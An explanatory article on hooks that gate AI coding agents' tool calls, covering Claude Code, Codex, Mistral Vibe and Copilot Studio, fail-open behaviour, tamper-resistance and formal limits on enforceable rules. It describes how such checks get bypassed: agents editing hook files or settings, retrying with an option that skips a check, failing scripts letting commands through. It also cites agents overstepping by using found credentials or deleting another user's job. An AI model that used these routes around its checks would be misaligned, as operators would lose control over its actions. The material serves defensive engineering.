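# Hooks that check an AI agent's actions before they run

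## How AI agents act through tools, and what a hook is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by using tools. The model only produces text. When that text contains a request to edit a file, run a command or send an email, other software, called the harness, carries it out. A hook is code that the harness runs automatically at a fixed point in the agent's work, whether or not the model requests it. Some hooks tidy up files or send notifications. The hooks that matter for safety run just before an action and can block it. For example, a few lines of code can stop an agent from deleting a directory, whatever led the model to request the deletion.

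### One turn of an agent

*Copilot Studio's New Harness*, from the newsletter powerplatstack, describes the harness as the layer that manages a loop in which the model decides what to do, the harness does it, and the result goes back to the model, which decides again. Microsoft's announcement *New and improved*, about its Copilot Studio product for building business agents, says the harness determines when to call the model, what context to give it and which tools to use.

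Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. One pass through the loop then goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the user's request, the conversation so far and a list of the available tools.
2. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. Here it names the shell tool and gives the command that runs the tests.
3. The harness runs any pre-action hook that matches the tool. The hook receives the tool's name and arguments, and lets the call pass or refuses it.
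4. If the call passes, and no other setting or person stops it, the harness carries it out. Only now does the model's request have any effect outside the conversation.
5. The harness runs any post-action hook, which can record or report what happened but cannot undo it.
6. The harness adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The model proposes another tool call or gives its final answer.

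The details of hooks differ between products. According to Mistral's *Hooks*, the documentation for the French company's coding agent Vibe, a pre-action hook runs before the user is asked for permission. If the hook refuses the call, the user never sees a prompt, and the model receives the hook's stated reason as an error message so that it can try something else. The hook can also rewrite the call's arguments, in which case the permission prompt shows the rewritten version. A post-action hook runs only if the tool ran, so a team that keeps its records through post-action hooks alone will have no entry for calls that a hook or a person refused, which are often the ones an investigator wants to see. A post-action hook can also return a "deny", but this only replaces the text that the model reads about the result and does not undo any changes the tool made.

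A hook is a program, so it can crash or hang. By default, if a hook is still running after 60 seconds, Mistral stops it, shows a warning and lets the tool call go ahead. Engineers call this failing open. With the "strict" setting, Mistral refuses the tool call after the same failure, which is called failing closed. Failing open keeps the agent working when a hook script has an error, but the broken check then gives no protection.

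### A rule in the prompt and a rule in code

The easiest way to restrict an agent is to write a rule into its instructions, such as "never change the production database". The model usually complies, but the rule is only part of the text it processes, and nothing in the harness enforces it. The model may lose track of the rule in a long conversation or misjudge whether it applies.

Hooks take that choice away from the model. *Automate actions with hooks*, Anthropic's guide for users of its coding agent Claude Code, calls this "deterministic control", meaning that certain things always happen, whether or not the model chooses to do them. Microsoft's *Configure agent hooks in Visual Studio Code* makes the same point about validating a tool call or recording an event. Mariano Gomez, a blogger on Microsoft's business software, describes a governance reviewer who wants to know that an agent always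 does something, not just when it finds it relevant. Gomez (2026) writes in *Copilot Studio* that before hooks, a builder could only improve the instructions and the tool descriptions and hope the agent would comply.

The harness guarantees that the code will run, but not that it will decide correctly. A check can refuse an action that the rules permit, which is a false block, or let a forbidden one through, which is a miss. Fixed code errs consistently, so a developer who finds a miss can reproduce and repair it. Until someone does, the check will let the same forbidden action through every time.

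A gate is a check that allows or refuses an action. A hook is one place to put a gate, but the maker of a harness can also build one in directly. Microsoft (2026) described a built-in gate for Copilot Studio in January 2026, months before the product had hooks. Before the agent carries out any tool action, Copilot Studio sends the planned call, with its parameters and the outputs of earlier steps, to Microsoft's security product Defender.

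### The spread of hooks since 2025

Anthropic added hooks to Claude Code on June 30, 2025, less than six weeks after the product's general release, according to Anthropic's *Release Notes* (2025). Hooks became generally available on all plans for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, on May 14, 2026. OpenAI's *Work with Codex from anywhere* (2026) suggests using them to scan prompts for secrets, run validators, log conversations, create memories and adapt Codex to particular code repositories. The list does not explicitly include stopping dangerous commands.

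An undated Mistral page documents nine types of hook for Vibe. Vibe does not run hooks from plugins written for the coding agents Claude Code or Kimi Code, so a rule written for one product does not automatically work in another. GitHub supports hooks in its Copilot agent in the cloud and in the terminal, and GitHub's *What are hooks?* lists approving and denying tool calls among their uses.

Copilot Studio is the latest of these and involves the least programming. Its hooks arrived in preview at the end of September 2026, according to Gomez, who cites a Microsoft documentation page last updated on September 29. They work only for agents on the GitHub Copilot harness, one of two that Copilot Studio offers. A hook there starts a workflow instead of running a script. The workflow is an automated sequence of steps, like those office staff already build in Microsoft's tools, and it can refuse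 the tool call.

### The other layers around an agent

Hooks are usually used alongside other controls. The simplest is the permission rule, a line in a settings file that sets whether calls matching a pattern are allowed, blocked or held for approval. Permission rules require no programming, but they can only distinguish between calls by pattern matching.

Under human approval, the harness pauses and shows a person the call. In Copilot Studio, that person can approve, approve for the rest of the session, or deny, according to Microsoft's product roadmap entry *Enabling makers to require human approval for tool calls*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the prompts they get and warns of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading closely what they approve. The figure alone does not prove carelessness, since most of what a coding agent proposes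 may well be harmless.

A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system or a virtual machine limits which files and network addresses a process can reach. It does not evaluate individual requests, so a command can still destroy anything inside the sandbox. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability and allowing network access weakens the isolation.

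An audit log records what the agent did so that people can detect and investigate problems afterwards. Post-action hooks often write this log. Microsoft recommends using them to log every tool call in its Azure SRE Agent, which maintains cloud systems, and says that hooks there complement the agent's other safety controls rather than replace them.

Finally, in a model-based check, a language model decides whether to allow an action. It can consider things that no pattern captures, such as what the user probably meant, but its mistakes are harder to predict. Model-based checks overlap with hooks, because Anthropic also lets a Claude Code hook use a model to decide.

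### The reference monitor

Computer security has an old standard for such checks. In 1972 a panel working for the US Air Force studied computers that people with different security clearances had to share. The panel was worried about malicious users with legitimate access who could write and run programs on the machine, whereas the designers of existing systems had guarded against accidents. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) sets out the panel's recommended approach, a reference monitor. This mechanism compares each attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what the program's user may do. The list amounts to a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and entries such as "read", "write" and "execute". *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) credits the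 underlying work to Lampson and to Graham and Denning.

Anderson required the mechanism to check every access, to be tamper-proof, and to be small enough that people can analyse and test it completely. Smallness supports the other two requirements, because there is no basis for calling the system secure unless someone can establish that the mechanism works correctly and always runs. Anderson also argued that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus, and so must itself be tamper-proof and verifiable.

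One of Anderson's examples, the Honeywell HIS 635 computer, shows how a system can fail the demands. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system ran mostly with that check suspended, even when working on a user's behalf. If the operating system counted as part of the check, it was still far too large to test completely, at between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions.

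A hook can be judged by the same three requirements. To check every access, it must cover every tool that the agent could use to get the same effect. Mistral warns that Vibe runs background commands through a different tool from ordinary shell commands, so a hook that matches only the shell tool does not run for background commands. Anthropic likewise notes that if a hook guards a file only against Claude Code's editing tools, shell commands can still change the file.

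Tampering is a practical worry because hooks are stored in ordinary files. Vibe reads a project's hooks from the working directory, where a coding agent normally makes its edits, so something other than the hook has to protect the hook file. A script of a dozen lines is small enough to read easily, but by Anderson's argument the security mechanism also includes the harness, a much larger program, because the harness decides whether to call the script and what to do if it crashes.

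Anderson also saw little chance of making a system secure by retrofit, and a hook is almost by definition a retrofit. How much this counts against hooks depends on what they have to stop, because controls that would fail against a determined intruder can still prevent many accidents.

### Why an agent takes a dangerous action

Both accidents and attacks occur with agents. Anthropic distinguishes four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous:

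- Overeagerness. The agent understands what the user wants and goes further than the user would approve, for instance by using a credential it happened to find.
- An honest mistake. The agent misjudges how far the effects reach, and treats a shared resource as if it were a test copy.
- Prompt injection. Somebody has planted instructions in a file, a web page or a tool's output, and these redirect the agent toward the attacker's ends.
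- A misaligned model. The model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic did not see this in practice when it described auto mode, at a time when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the model doing the checking.

A pre-action hook receives the action but not the reason for it. In Vibe, the hook gets the tool's name, its arguments, the working directory and the location of the conversation's transcript. A hook could open the transcript, but fixed code can't reliably infer a motive from a conversation, and the motive may not be written there. For many rules, the motive hardly matters. Anthropic observes that the defence in all four cases is to block the action. If a company never wants an agent to delete branches on its shared code server, a hook that refuses such deletions works equally well whether the agent is following a planted instruction or has misunderstood something.

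Hooks can't easily check actions that are right in one conversation and wrong in another. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else. A hook would receive only a well-formed request to delete a job that exists. Unless the hook can look up who owns the job, it has to refuse all such requests, allow them all, or refer them to a person.

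The reason an agent attempts a blocked action also affects what it does after the refusal. An agent that made an honest mistake can read the explanation and correct itself, while one following an attacker's instructions may look for another way to get the same result. Overeager agents do this too. In another of Anthropic's examples, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. A hook that covers only one route to an action may therefore stop the first attempt but not the second, even when no attacker is involved.

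## How a hook stops a command in Claude Code

The main example in Anthropic's *Hooks reference* is a hook that stops Claude Code from running `rm -rf /tmp/build`. On Mac and Linux, `rm -rf` deletes a directory and everything in it without asking for confirmation. Claude Code can run hooks at 33 points, called events, such as the start of a session, the arrival of a user's prompt or a change of model. The example uses PreToolUse, the event for pre-action hooks.

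### A refused deletion, step by step

The hook consists of a short script, which looks for the text `rm -rf` in a command, and an entry in a settings file, which names the event, the tool to watch and the script to run. When the model proposes the deletion, five things happen:

1. The PreToolUse event fires. Claude Code writes out the proposed call as JSON, a standard text format for structured data. It includes the tool's name (Bash, the shell tool) and the full command, along with details such as the working directory and the current permission mode.
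2. Claude Code compares the tool's name with the matcher in the settings entry. The matcher is "Bash", so the entry applies. For a call to a file-editing tool, Claude Code would skip the hook.
3. Claude Code checks an optional condition, which here limits the hook to `rm` commands. This saves time, because the script never starts for a command such as `npm test`, which runs a project's tests.
4. The script reads the JSON, extracts the command and searches it for `rm -rf`. It finds the text and prints the decision "deny" with the reason "Destructive command blocked by hook".
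5. Claude Code reads the decision, cancels the call and passes the reason to the model, which can then try something else.

If the model had proposed `rm file.txt`, the script would have run, found nothing to block and ended without printing a decision. Claude Code does not treat a missing decision as approval, so the call would still have gone through the normal permission checks, which can refuse it or ask the user.

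A directory called `/tmp/build` probably holds temporary files that are safe to delete, so this refusal may well be a false block. The script can't distinguish safe deletions from harmful ones because it only searches for a piece of text. For the same reason, it misses deletions written another way, a weakness that the Tether system, discussed later, is designed to fix. A second script in the reference refuses every command that begins with "rm", including `rmdir`, which removes only empty directories.

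A matcher can be wrong without anyone noticing. Matchers are case-sensitive, and one that contains only ordinary letters, digits and a few other characters must equal the tool's name exactly. For example, if an outside server called "memory" offers tools whose names all start with `mcp__memory__`, the matcher `mcp__memory` matches none of them. On Windows, Claude Code may run commands through a PowerShell tool instead of Bash, and a hook that matches only Bash doesn't run for those commands.

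Claude Code is more cautious with the condition in step 3. It checks each part of a compound command against the condition, and runs the hook if it cannot work out what the command would do. Even so, Anthropic calls the condition "best-effort" and advises using permission rules instead of a hook to enforce a hard allow or deny. A developer can also leave out the condition, so that Claude Code starts the script for every shell command.

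### Decisions and exit codes

A PreToolUse hook can return one of four decisions:

- Allow. Claude Code skips the permission prompt that it would otherwise show.
- Deny. Claude Code cancels the call and gives the model the reason.
- Ask. Claude Code shows the user a permission prompt with the hook's reason. In an unattended run where nobody can answer, it denies the call.
- Defer. Claude Code ends the turn and keeps the call pending, so that the program that started the agent can collect an answer from a person and resume. This works only in non-interactive runs, and only if the model proposed a single call. Otherwise Claude Code logs a warning and ignores the decision, so "defer" is no substitute for "deny".

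The hook can also rewrite the call's arguments, and Claude Code then applies its permission rules to the new version. If two hooks rewrite the same call, Anthropic does not guarantee which version will run.

A script can also respond without printing JSON by using its exit code, the number a program returns to the operating system when it ends. Code 0 alone doesn't block the call. Code 2 blocks it even if the script also printed "allow", and the script's error output is passed to the model as the reason.

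With any other exit code, Claude Code normally reports an error and lets the call continue to the permission checks. This includes code 1, which Unix programs conventionally return when they fail. A script can therefore recognise a forbidden command, print a warning and exit with 1, and the command can still run. *Claude Code Hooks Explained*, a blog post whose details were current on July 1, 2026, calls this the "single biggest hook footgun". dak-dev's *Pitfalls*, a page on a personal site, also ranks it as the most dangerous mistake in writing hooks.

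A Python script that stops because of an unhandled error exits with code 1, so by default a crash in the check does not block the command. But if the script has printed a valid decision before exiting with code 1, Claude Code ignores the exit code and follows the decision.

### When the hook itself fails

Some hooks use a server instead of a script. An HTTP hook sends the proposed call to a web address, where a company's policy server can decide whether to allow it. Another type calls a tool on a connected server to make that decision. Both types depend on a connection that can break.

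By default, nearly all of these failures fail open, meaning the call continues to the normal permission checks. Since version 2.1.295, Claude Code has had an `onFailure` setting that makes many of them fail closed when set to "block".

| What goes wrong | Default | With `onFailure` set to "block" |
|---|---|---|
| The script is missing or cannot start | Open | Closed |
| The script crashes with code 1 and prints no decision | Open | Closed |
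| The script runs past its time limit | Open | Closed |
| An HTTP hook times out, cannot connect or gets an error status | Open | Closed |
| The hook prints broken JSON and exits with 0 | Open | Closed |
| The server behind a hook tool is not connected | Open | Setting not available |
| Other text comes before the JSON refusal, and the script exits with 0 | Open | Open |
| The script hits an internal error but still exits with 0 | Open | Open |

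Script, HTTP and tool hooks time out after ten minutes by default. Claude Code then cancels the hook, discards its output and sends the call on to the permission checks. Anthropic warns developers not to "count on a stalled hook to act as a gate". Claude CLI Mastery's *Hooks as Guardrails* recommends a limit of five seconds or less for security checks. This spares the user a long wait, but unless the hook fails closed, a call moves on without the security check whenever the policy server takes too long to respond.

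In two cases, a failed hook can block the call by default. Developers who build applications with Anthropic's Agent SDK can write hooks as functions inside the application, and Claude Code blocks the call if one of these functions times out. For the equivalent hook on user prompts, Anthropic explains that the function may be a policy gate that "must not fail open". On Windows, a failed script hook can block the call by default if Claude Code cannot find Git Bash, a Unix-style shell. Once someone installs Git Bash, the same hook fails open. A team that shares one settings file may therefore have different protection on different machines unless it sets `onFailure` explicitly.

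The problems in the last two rows of the table are harder to fix because Claude Code detects no failure. In the first, a script prints a valid refusal after the user's shell has printed a greeting such as "Shell ready". Claude Code treats the whole output as ordinary text and ignores the refusal. The script exited with 0, so no error appears in the transcript.

The `rm` example shows the other case. Its script uses `jq`, a small program that reads JSON, which Anthropic tells readers to install first. If `jq` is missing, the script ends up with an empty command, finds no `rm -rf` in it and exits with 0, so every deletion gets past the hook. Setting `onFailure` to "block" does not help, because an exit code of 0 counts as success. The script needs an extra line that checks whether it received a command and exits with 2 if it did not. Refusing with code 2 also solves the greeting problem, because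 code 2 blocks the call whatever else the output contains.

### Which decision wins

When several hooks match the same call, Claude Code runs them in parallel, waits for all of them to finish and applies the most restrictive decision. From most to least restrictive, the decisions are deny, defer, ask and allow. The other hooks still run if one denies the call, so a hook that sends a message or changes a file will do so even if Claude Code then blocks the call.

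A hook can make Claude Code stricter than its permission rules, but not more lenient. If a hook returns "allow" but a rule in the settings denies the call, Claude Code still blocks the call. This includes deny lists set by an administrator. If a rule requires a prompt, Claude Code still prompts the user.

A hook can block a call even when the user has turned off permission prompts with `bypassPermissions` mode, which can be started with the option `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. Pre-action hooks run before Claude Code checks the permission mode, so a "deny" still applies. According to Anthropic, this lets an organisation enforce a policy that users cannot avoid by switching modes.

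The exception is a mod, a kind of plugin that runs its own functions inside Claude Code. A mod can approve a call that a pre-action hook has blocked if the machine has no administrator-managed configuration and the session does not use a Team or Enterprise plan login. On many individual developers' machines, then, an installed mod can override a hook's refusal, although changing the mode cannot.

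### Who can change a hook

Anderson's 1972 report required a reference monitor to be tamper-proof. Whether a Claude Code hook comes close to meeting that requirement depends on where its settings and script are stored.

Hooks in a user's settings file apply to all of that user's projects. Hooks in a project's settings file apply only to that project, and developers can share the file through the code repository. Administrators can define managed hooks for a whole organisation. Plugins can also supply hooks, and so can the files that define an agent's reusable skills or its subagents.

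Claude Code combines the hooks from all these places. Users and projects can add hooks, but they cannot remove an administrator's. The `disableAllHooks` setting disables managed hooks only if an administrator sets it.

User and project hooks have weaker protection. Claude Code normally picks up edits to a settings file within seconds, without a restart. Any person or program that can write to a project's settings file can therefore remove that project's hooks during a session, and this may include the agent.

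Claude Code offers a partial defence. When a settings file changes during a session, the ConfigChange event fires, and a hook on this event can reject the change. This keeps the new settings out of the running session, but Anthropic does not say that it restores the file, so a later session may well load them. ConfigChange also does not fire when someone edits the `rm` script, because the script is a separate file inside the project and not a settings file. A hook on the FileChanged event can detect edits to the script, but it runs after the edit and cannot block it.

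Administrators have a stronger option, `allowManagedHooksOnly`, which makes Claude Code ignore hooks from users, projects and plugins, except plugins that the administrator has forced on. Developers lose any protective hooks of their own, but a repository can no longer supply hooks, which would run with the user's full permissions. In an interactive session, Claude Code doesn't run hooks from settings files until the user confirms that they trust the folder. In an unattended run it skips this confirmation, so hooks in a stranger's repository can run immediately.

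Managed hooks come closest to Anderson's requirement, but they meet it only if the operating system protects them. Commands that the agent runs on a developer's machine normally have the developer's access rights, so the managed settings and the scripts they call must both be stored where the developer's account cannot write. If an administrator locks the settings but leaves a script in the developer's home folder, the agent could still edit the script and change which commands it blocks.

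User and project hooks do not meet the requirement, because the account that runs the agent can usually change them. These hooks can still stop an agent that makes an ordinary mistake and has no reason to change them.

### What post-action hooks are good for

Claude Code's post-action hooks, like Vibe's, cannot undo a tool call. They run on the PostToolUse event, which fires after a call has succeeded, so exit code 2 only shows the hook's message to the model. A hook can replace the result that the model reads, for instance to hide a password, but monitoring data still contains the original.

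Post-action hooks are useful for work that should follow an action:

- Formatting. One of the examples in the guide runs the code formatter Prettier on every file that the agent edits.
- Tests. A hook can start a project's tests in the background after each edit and give the model the results on the next turn.
- Feedback. If the agent edits a file that another program generates, a hook can tell it which source file to change instead.
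- Logging. A hook can add each successful command to a file, or send it to a company's audit service.

A post-action hook can also limit further damage by making Claude Code stop the agent altogether. If the agent has just deleted the wrong directory, stopping it doesn't restore that directory but does prevent it from deleting another.

Logs written this way have gaps. A command can do damage before it fails, but failed calls trigger a separate event instead of PostToolUse. If the user presses Esc, Claude Code cancels any post-action hooks that are running. For a complete record of file changes, including those made by shell commands, Anthropic suggests a hook that scans the whole project at the end of each turn.

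A developer can log refused commands as well by putting the logging in a pre-action hook. In another of the guide's examples, one pre-action hook logs every shell command while a second refuses deletions. The two run in parallel, so the log includes the deletions that Claude Code blocks.

### The dispute over "deterministic"

*Claude Code Hooks Explained* warns that exit code 1 does not block anything, though it also describes hooks as the only layer around the agent that "guarantees anything". That is a stronger claim than Anthropic's promise of "deterministic control".

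dak-dev makes the opposite point, that hooks "fail silently": in most cases a faulty hook does not crash or report an error, but simply stops enforcing its rule. On this view, a hook that fails open is a poor basis for a mandatory rule, because nothing stops the forbidden command on the day the hook breaks. The page reports that every pitfall it lists has caused real problems in production. That is one developer's account, but Anthropic confirms the mechanism, warning that a policy hook with a wrong path or a crashing script "lets everything through" by default.

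Only some hook failures are silent. Claude Code shows an error notice in the transcript when a pre-action hook crashes or exits with the wrong code, but not when stray text hides a refusal or the script puts its decision in the wrong place in the JSON. In an unattended run, there may be nobody to read the notice.

Claude Code always tries to run a matching hook, but by default it carries on with the command if the attempt fails. Anthropic is comparing hooks with instructions in a prompt, and its promise holds for that comparison. The critics are asking a partly different question, which is whether the rule will hold every time. That also requires the script to exist, start, finish in time and answer in the right format.

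Some developers want a hook to allow the action when its check cannot run. The Prompt Shelf, a site with advice on Claude Code, gives sample scripts that allow the operation when a security service is unreachable, on the grounds that "Claude should still be able to do its job". This is sensible for a style check, or where a second control would catch the same action, but it is a bad choice for a rule such as "never change the production database", because the rule would not be enforced while the service was down. Setting `onFailure` to "block" would not change how these scripts behave, since they catch the connection error themselves and exit with 0.

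A developer can make a hook fail closed by refusing with code 2, setting `onFailure` to "block" and making the script refuse whenever it cannot read its input. This handles crashes, missing scripts, timeouts and unreachable servers, which make up most of the critics' complaint. But an outage then stops work. For example, if the hook covers the shell tool and its policy server goes down, the agent cannot run any shell commands until the server returns.

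The reply does not cover cases where the hook never runs. The matcher may name the wrong tool, someone may have disabled the hook, or the action may take a route that does not trigger the event, a problem discussed in the section on OpenAI's Codex. A fail-closed setting also cannot help when the script runs correctly but applies a bad rule, such as searching for only one spelling of a dangerous command.

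A permission rule is safer for a ban that a simple pattern can express, because there is no script to crash. A fail-closed hook is more useful when the decision needs code, for example to look up who owns a file. A team can test such a hook by breaking it on purpose. Anthropic suggests leaving the script missing and asking the agent to run `ls`, which only lists files. If the hook fails closed, Claude Code refuses to run the command.

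## Which rules a hook can enforce, shown on an email and payments assistant

Even a hook that always runs and never crashes can't enforce every rule. It must decide before the action happens, using only the proposed call, its record of earlier calls and any facts it can look up. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out mathematically which rules such a check can enforce. The running example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money under three rules:

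- Personal data. Never email personal data to a recipient who is not on the approved list.
- Daily cap. Never transfer more than a fixed total to any one recipient in a day.
- Revocation. After the user revokes access, send nothing more.

A hook can enforce the cap and the revocation rule exactly, as long as it keeps correct records. The personal-data rule depends on what an email means, so any automatic check will sometimes get it wrong.

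### Safety properties

A rule is a safety property if every violation is visible after a finite number of actions, regardless of how much harm the violation does. The revocation rule is a safety property, because an email sent after the revocation breaks it at once and nothing later can repair that. The rule "a confirmation eventually follows every payment" is not a safety property, because the confirmation may still come no matter how long a payment has gone unconfirmed.

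More precisely, let P be the set of endless runs of actions that a rule permits. P is a safety property if every run outside P starts with a finite sequence of actions, called a bad prefix, that no further actions can extend into a run in P.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies execution monitors, which watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Examples include firewalls and the reference monitors that Anderson described. Schneider proved that execution monitors can enforce only safety properties. A monitor sees only the steps so far, so it cannot allow a violation on the assumption that a later step will correct it, because the program might stop before that step.

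One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it blocks all sending in the second. The revocation rule works the same way, with the hook storing one yes-or-no value for whether the user has revoked access and blocking every email once they have. The hook can enforce the rule only if it checks every way of sending a message, and Schneider warns that some may be well hidden.

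A monitor can't enforce every safety property. Schneider's counterexample is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. The monitor can detect a violation as soon as the time is up, but it can't prevent one, because it can't stop time from passing. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program.

### Ray's test for an enforceable rule

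Ray adapts this theory to agents. The gate refuses a single call instead of ending the program, the actions carry data such as names and amounts, and nobody can undo an action once it has happened. The gate must meet two requirements:

- Soundness. Whatever the agent proposes, the actions that go through never break the rule.
- Transparency. If everything the agent proposes obeys the rule, the gate never blocks or changes anything.

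Without transparency the problem would be trivial, because a gate that refuses everything is sound. Ray's Theorem 1 covers any rule P that permits at least one run:

A gate can enforce P ⇔ P is a safety property and Good(P) ∈ RA[T; Π]

Good(P) is the set of finite runs that do not yet contain a violation. Π is a fixed list of yes-or-no facts the gate can look up, such as whether an address is on the approved list. The theorem assumes the answers are correct. T is the set of tests the gate may apply to data, such as whether a total exceeds a limit. RA[T; Π] is everything a register automaton can recognise with those tests and facts. A register automaton is a simple machine that reads actions one at a time. It has a fixed number of states, and it can store some data values and keep counters, including a separate counter for each recipient.

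A gate can enforce a rule if and only if every violation shows up in finite time and a machine of this kind can tell at each action whether one has occurred.

The proof from right to left assumes a machine that recognises the good runs and uses it to build the gate. The gate runs this machine alongside the agent and, before each action, checks which state the action would lead to. If that state is bad, the gate refuses the action and the machine stays in its current state. The gate is sound because the machine never enters a bad state. It is transparent because a run that obeys the rule never leads to a bad state, so the gate refuses none of its actions.

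For the other direction, suppose that a gate is sound and transparent but the rule is not a safety property. Then some forbidden run x has no bad prefix, which means that each of its beginnings is also the beginning of a permitted run. If the agent proposes x one action at a time, transparency forces the gate to allow each action, because the run so far could still become a permitted one. The gate therefore allows all of x, which contradicts soundness, so the rule must be a safety property. The gate also supplies the machine that the theorem requires. The machine accepts a finite run if the gate would allow every action in it, and the accepted runs are exactly the good ones.

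Ray also proves that the gate cannot enforce any additional rules by rewriting calls, though a harmless substitute may be more useful to the user than a refusal.

### The daily cap with numbers

Suppose the cap is 1,000. The hook stores a total, s, for each recipient on each day. When the assistant proposes to transfer an amount v, the hook checks whether s + v ≤ 1,000. If so, it allows the transfer and adds v to s. Otherwise, it refuses the transfer and leaves s unchanged.

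| Day | Proposed transfer | Total before | Total if allowed | Decision | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 400 to Alice | 0 | 400 | Allow | 400 |
| Monday | 500 to Alice | 400 | 900 | Allow | 900 |
| Monday | 200 to Alice | 900 | 1,100 | Refuse | 900 |
| Monday | 200 to Bob | 0 | 200 | Allow | 200 |
| Monday | 100 to Alice | 900 | 1,000 | Allow | 1,000 |
| Tuesday | 200 to Alice | 0 | 200 | Allow | 200 |

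A hook that looked only at the current call would allow all six transfers, since none exceeds 1,000 by itself. The hook needs to keep a running total, and if it is a script that starts afresh for each call, it has to store that total in a file or database. Like the hook itself, the stored total must be tamper-proof, or the agent could reset it to zero.

The date must come from a clock that the agent can't influence. If the hook took the date from the call's arguments, the model could put Tuesday's date on a Monday transfer and have it counted from a total of zero. Ray therefore assumes a trusted component that attaches the day to each transfer. Each day has its own totals, so the hook never has to reset them.

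The theorem doesn't cover some practical details. If two copies of the hook check two transfers of 100 at the same moment, each may read a total of 900 and allow its transfer, so the hook has to lock the record while it checks and updates it. If a person declines a transfer after the hook has counted it, the total is too high and the hook may later refuse a permitted transfer. Someone with two account numbers gets two caps unless the hook can link the accounts.

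Ray also asks whether software can check a rule before anyone relies on it, for instance to find out whether the rule could ever refuse anything. No program can do this for every rule in a language that lets rules use two counters that go up and down and test whether each is zero. Caps and revocation rules belong to a simpler class that a program can always check. Their totals only grow, so the program can treat all totals above the cap as the same. Each recipient's total is also independent of the others, so the program needs to examine only one recipient.

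### Why no hook can guarantee a later confirmation

One rule might require that a confirmation eventually follow every payment. The hook has to allow or refuse a payment as soon as the assistant proposes it. If the hook refuses, it may block a payment that the assistant would have later confirmed, so it is not transparent. If it allows the payment and the confirmation never comes, the money has already gone, so the hook is not sound.

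A monitor could also queue the payment, report to the assistant that it succeeded, and wait until the assistant issues the confirmation before carrying out both. If the assistant never issues the confirmation, the payment is not made. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker analysed monitors of this kind in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005).

This works only if the program can continue without the action's real result. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that needs a reply to an email, since nobody can reply while the email is still in a queue. The method also fails for some rules with overlapping obligations. If each confirmation settled only one payment, and the assistant always started a new payment before confirming the previous one, the payments in the queue might never all be confirmed at the same time.

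Developers can often replace such a rule with one that a hook can enforce. They could require the confirmation before the payment, or make the hook refuse every action except a confirmation once a payment has gone out. Schneider describes a similar rule for a shop, which may do nothing but deliver once a customer has paid. The rule does not guarantee delivery, because the shop can stop working altogether. An assistant could also stop before it sends the confirmation.

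### Rules that depend on judgement

A hook can easily check one part of the personal-data rule, whether the recipient is on the approved list. It is harder to check whether an email contains personal data, because a sentence such as "the tenant in flat 4 has been ill again" may identify someone without giving a name or phone number. A pattern that searches for phone numbers would miss it. A language model might catch it, but would sometimes also flag harmless text.

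Suppose a judge gives each email a risk score and the hook blocks every email at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold lets fewer violations through but blocks more permitted emails. Ray measured this tradeoff on 60 labelled actions, using a small open model with 3 billion parameters as the judge. When the threshold was set to let through less than 30% of violations, the hook missed 14.6% of them and blocked 9% of permitted actions. When the limit was 20%, it missed 11.8% and blocked 15%. When the limit was 10%, it missed 6.9% but blocked 58% of permitted actions.

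Ray's Theorem 2 describes the best possible trade-off. Let I be the information available before the action, β the highest acceptable miss rate, and B*(β) the lowest false-block rate that any gate using I can achieve. Then:

B*(β) = roc(β)

The function roc is the judge's ROC curve, which plots one kind of error against the other. The best gate divides the probability of the evidence if the action is forbidden by its probability if the action is permitted, and blocks the action when that ratio is high enough. No combination of thresholds and rules can do better with the same information. More information, such as the earlier conversation, can improve the curve, but only if the judge uses it well.

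Small miss rates add up over a long task. If a judge independently misses 5% of violations and an agent makes 20 forbidden attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Ray uses conformal risk control, which takes a sample of known violations and chooses a threshold guaranteed to keep the expected miss rate on similar violations below a target. A target of 5% requires at least 19 examples, and with fewer the method blocks everything. Keeping the risk below 5% over a task of 20 actions would require 399 examples if the risk is divided equally among the actions. The guarantee also assumes that future violations resemble the sample, and attackers have an incentive to make theirs different.

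### When blocking changes what the agent does next

Theorem 2 assumes that the gate's decisions do not affect what the agent proposes, but an agent may try another route after a refusal.

Ray shows the problem with two imaginary systems that each take two steps. Without a gate, they behave identically, and the judge gives every proposal the same score. Suppose the first proposal is forbidden half the time. A gate that must let no violation through has to block it every time. In the first system, the proposal after a block is always permitted. In the second, it is forbidden half the time, so the gate has to block it every time too. The gate therefore blocks an average of 0.5 permitted actions per run in the first system and 1 in the second.

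The judge's scores and the recordings of the agent running without a gate are the same for both systems, so nobody could predict this difference from them. A developer has to test the agent with blocking switched on.

If the developer knows how the agent responds to refusals, Ray's Theorem 3 gives a way to calculate the best gate. A gate that uses the whole history can block considerably fewer permitted proposals than one that doesn't. In a small example where the agent retries after a refusal and at most 5% of runs may be unsafe, a gate that uses the whole history blocks 0.551 permitted proposals per run. The best gate that uses only the current score and step blocks 0.863, and one with a single fixed threshold blocks 1.137.

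### Ray's experiments

Ray tested 23 models as judges on 97 ordinary user requests and 35 attackers' goals from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. The best judge gave an attacker's goal a higher risk score than an ordinary request about 86% of the time, and the worst did so 66% of the time. With a target of missing 5% of attackers' goals, the method blocked everything for all 23 judges, because it was calibrated on half of the 35 goals, which was too few for that target. With a target of 10%, Google's Gemma 2 9B missed 1% of the attackers' goals and blocked 78% of the ordinary requests.

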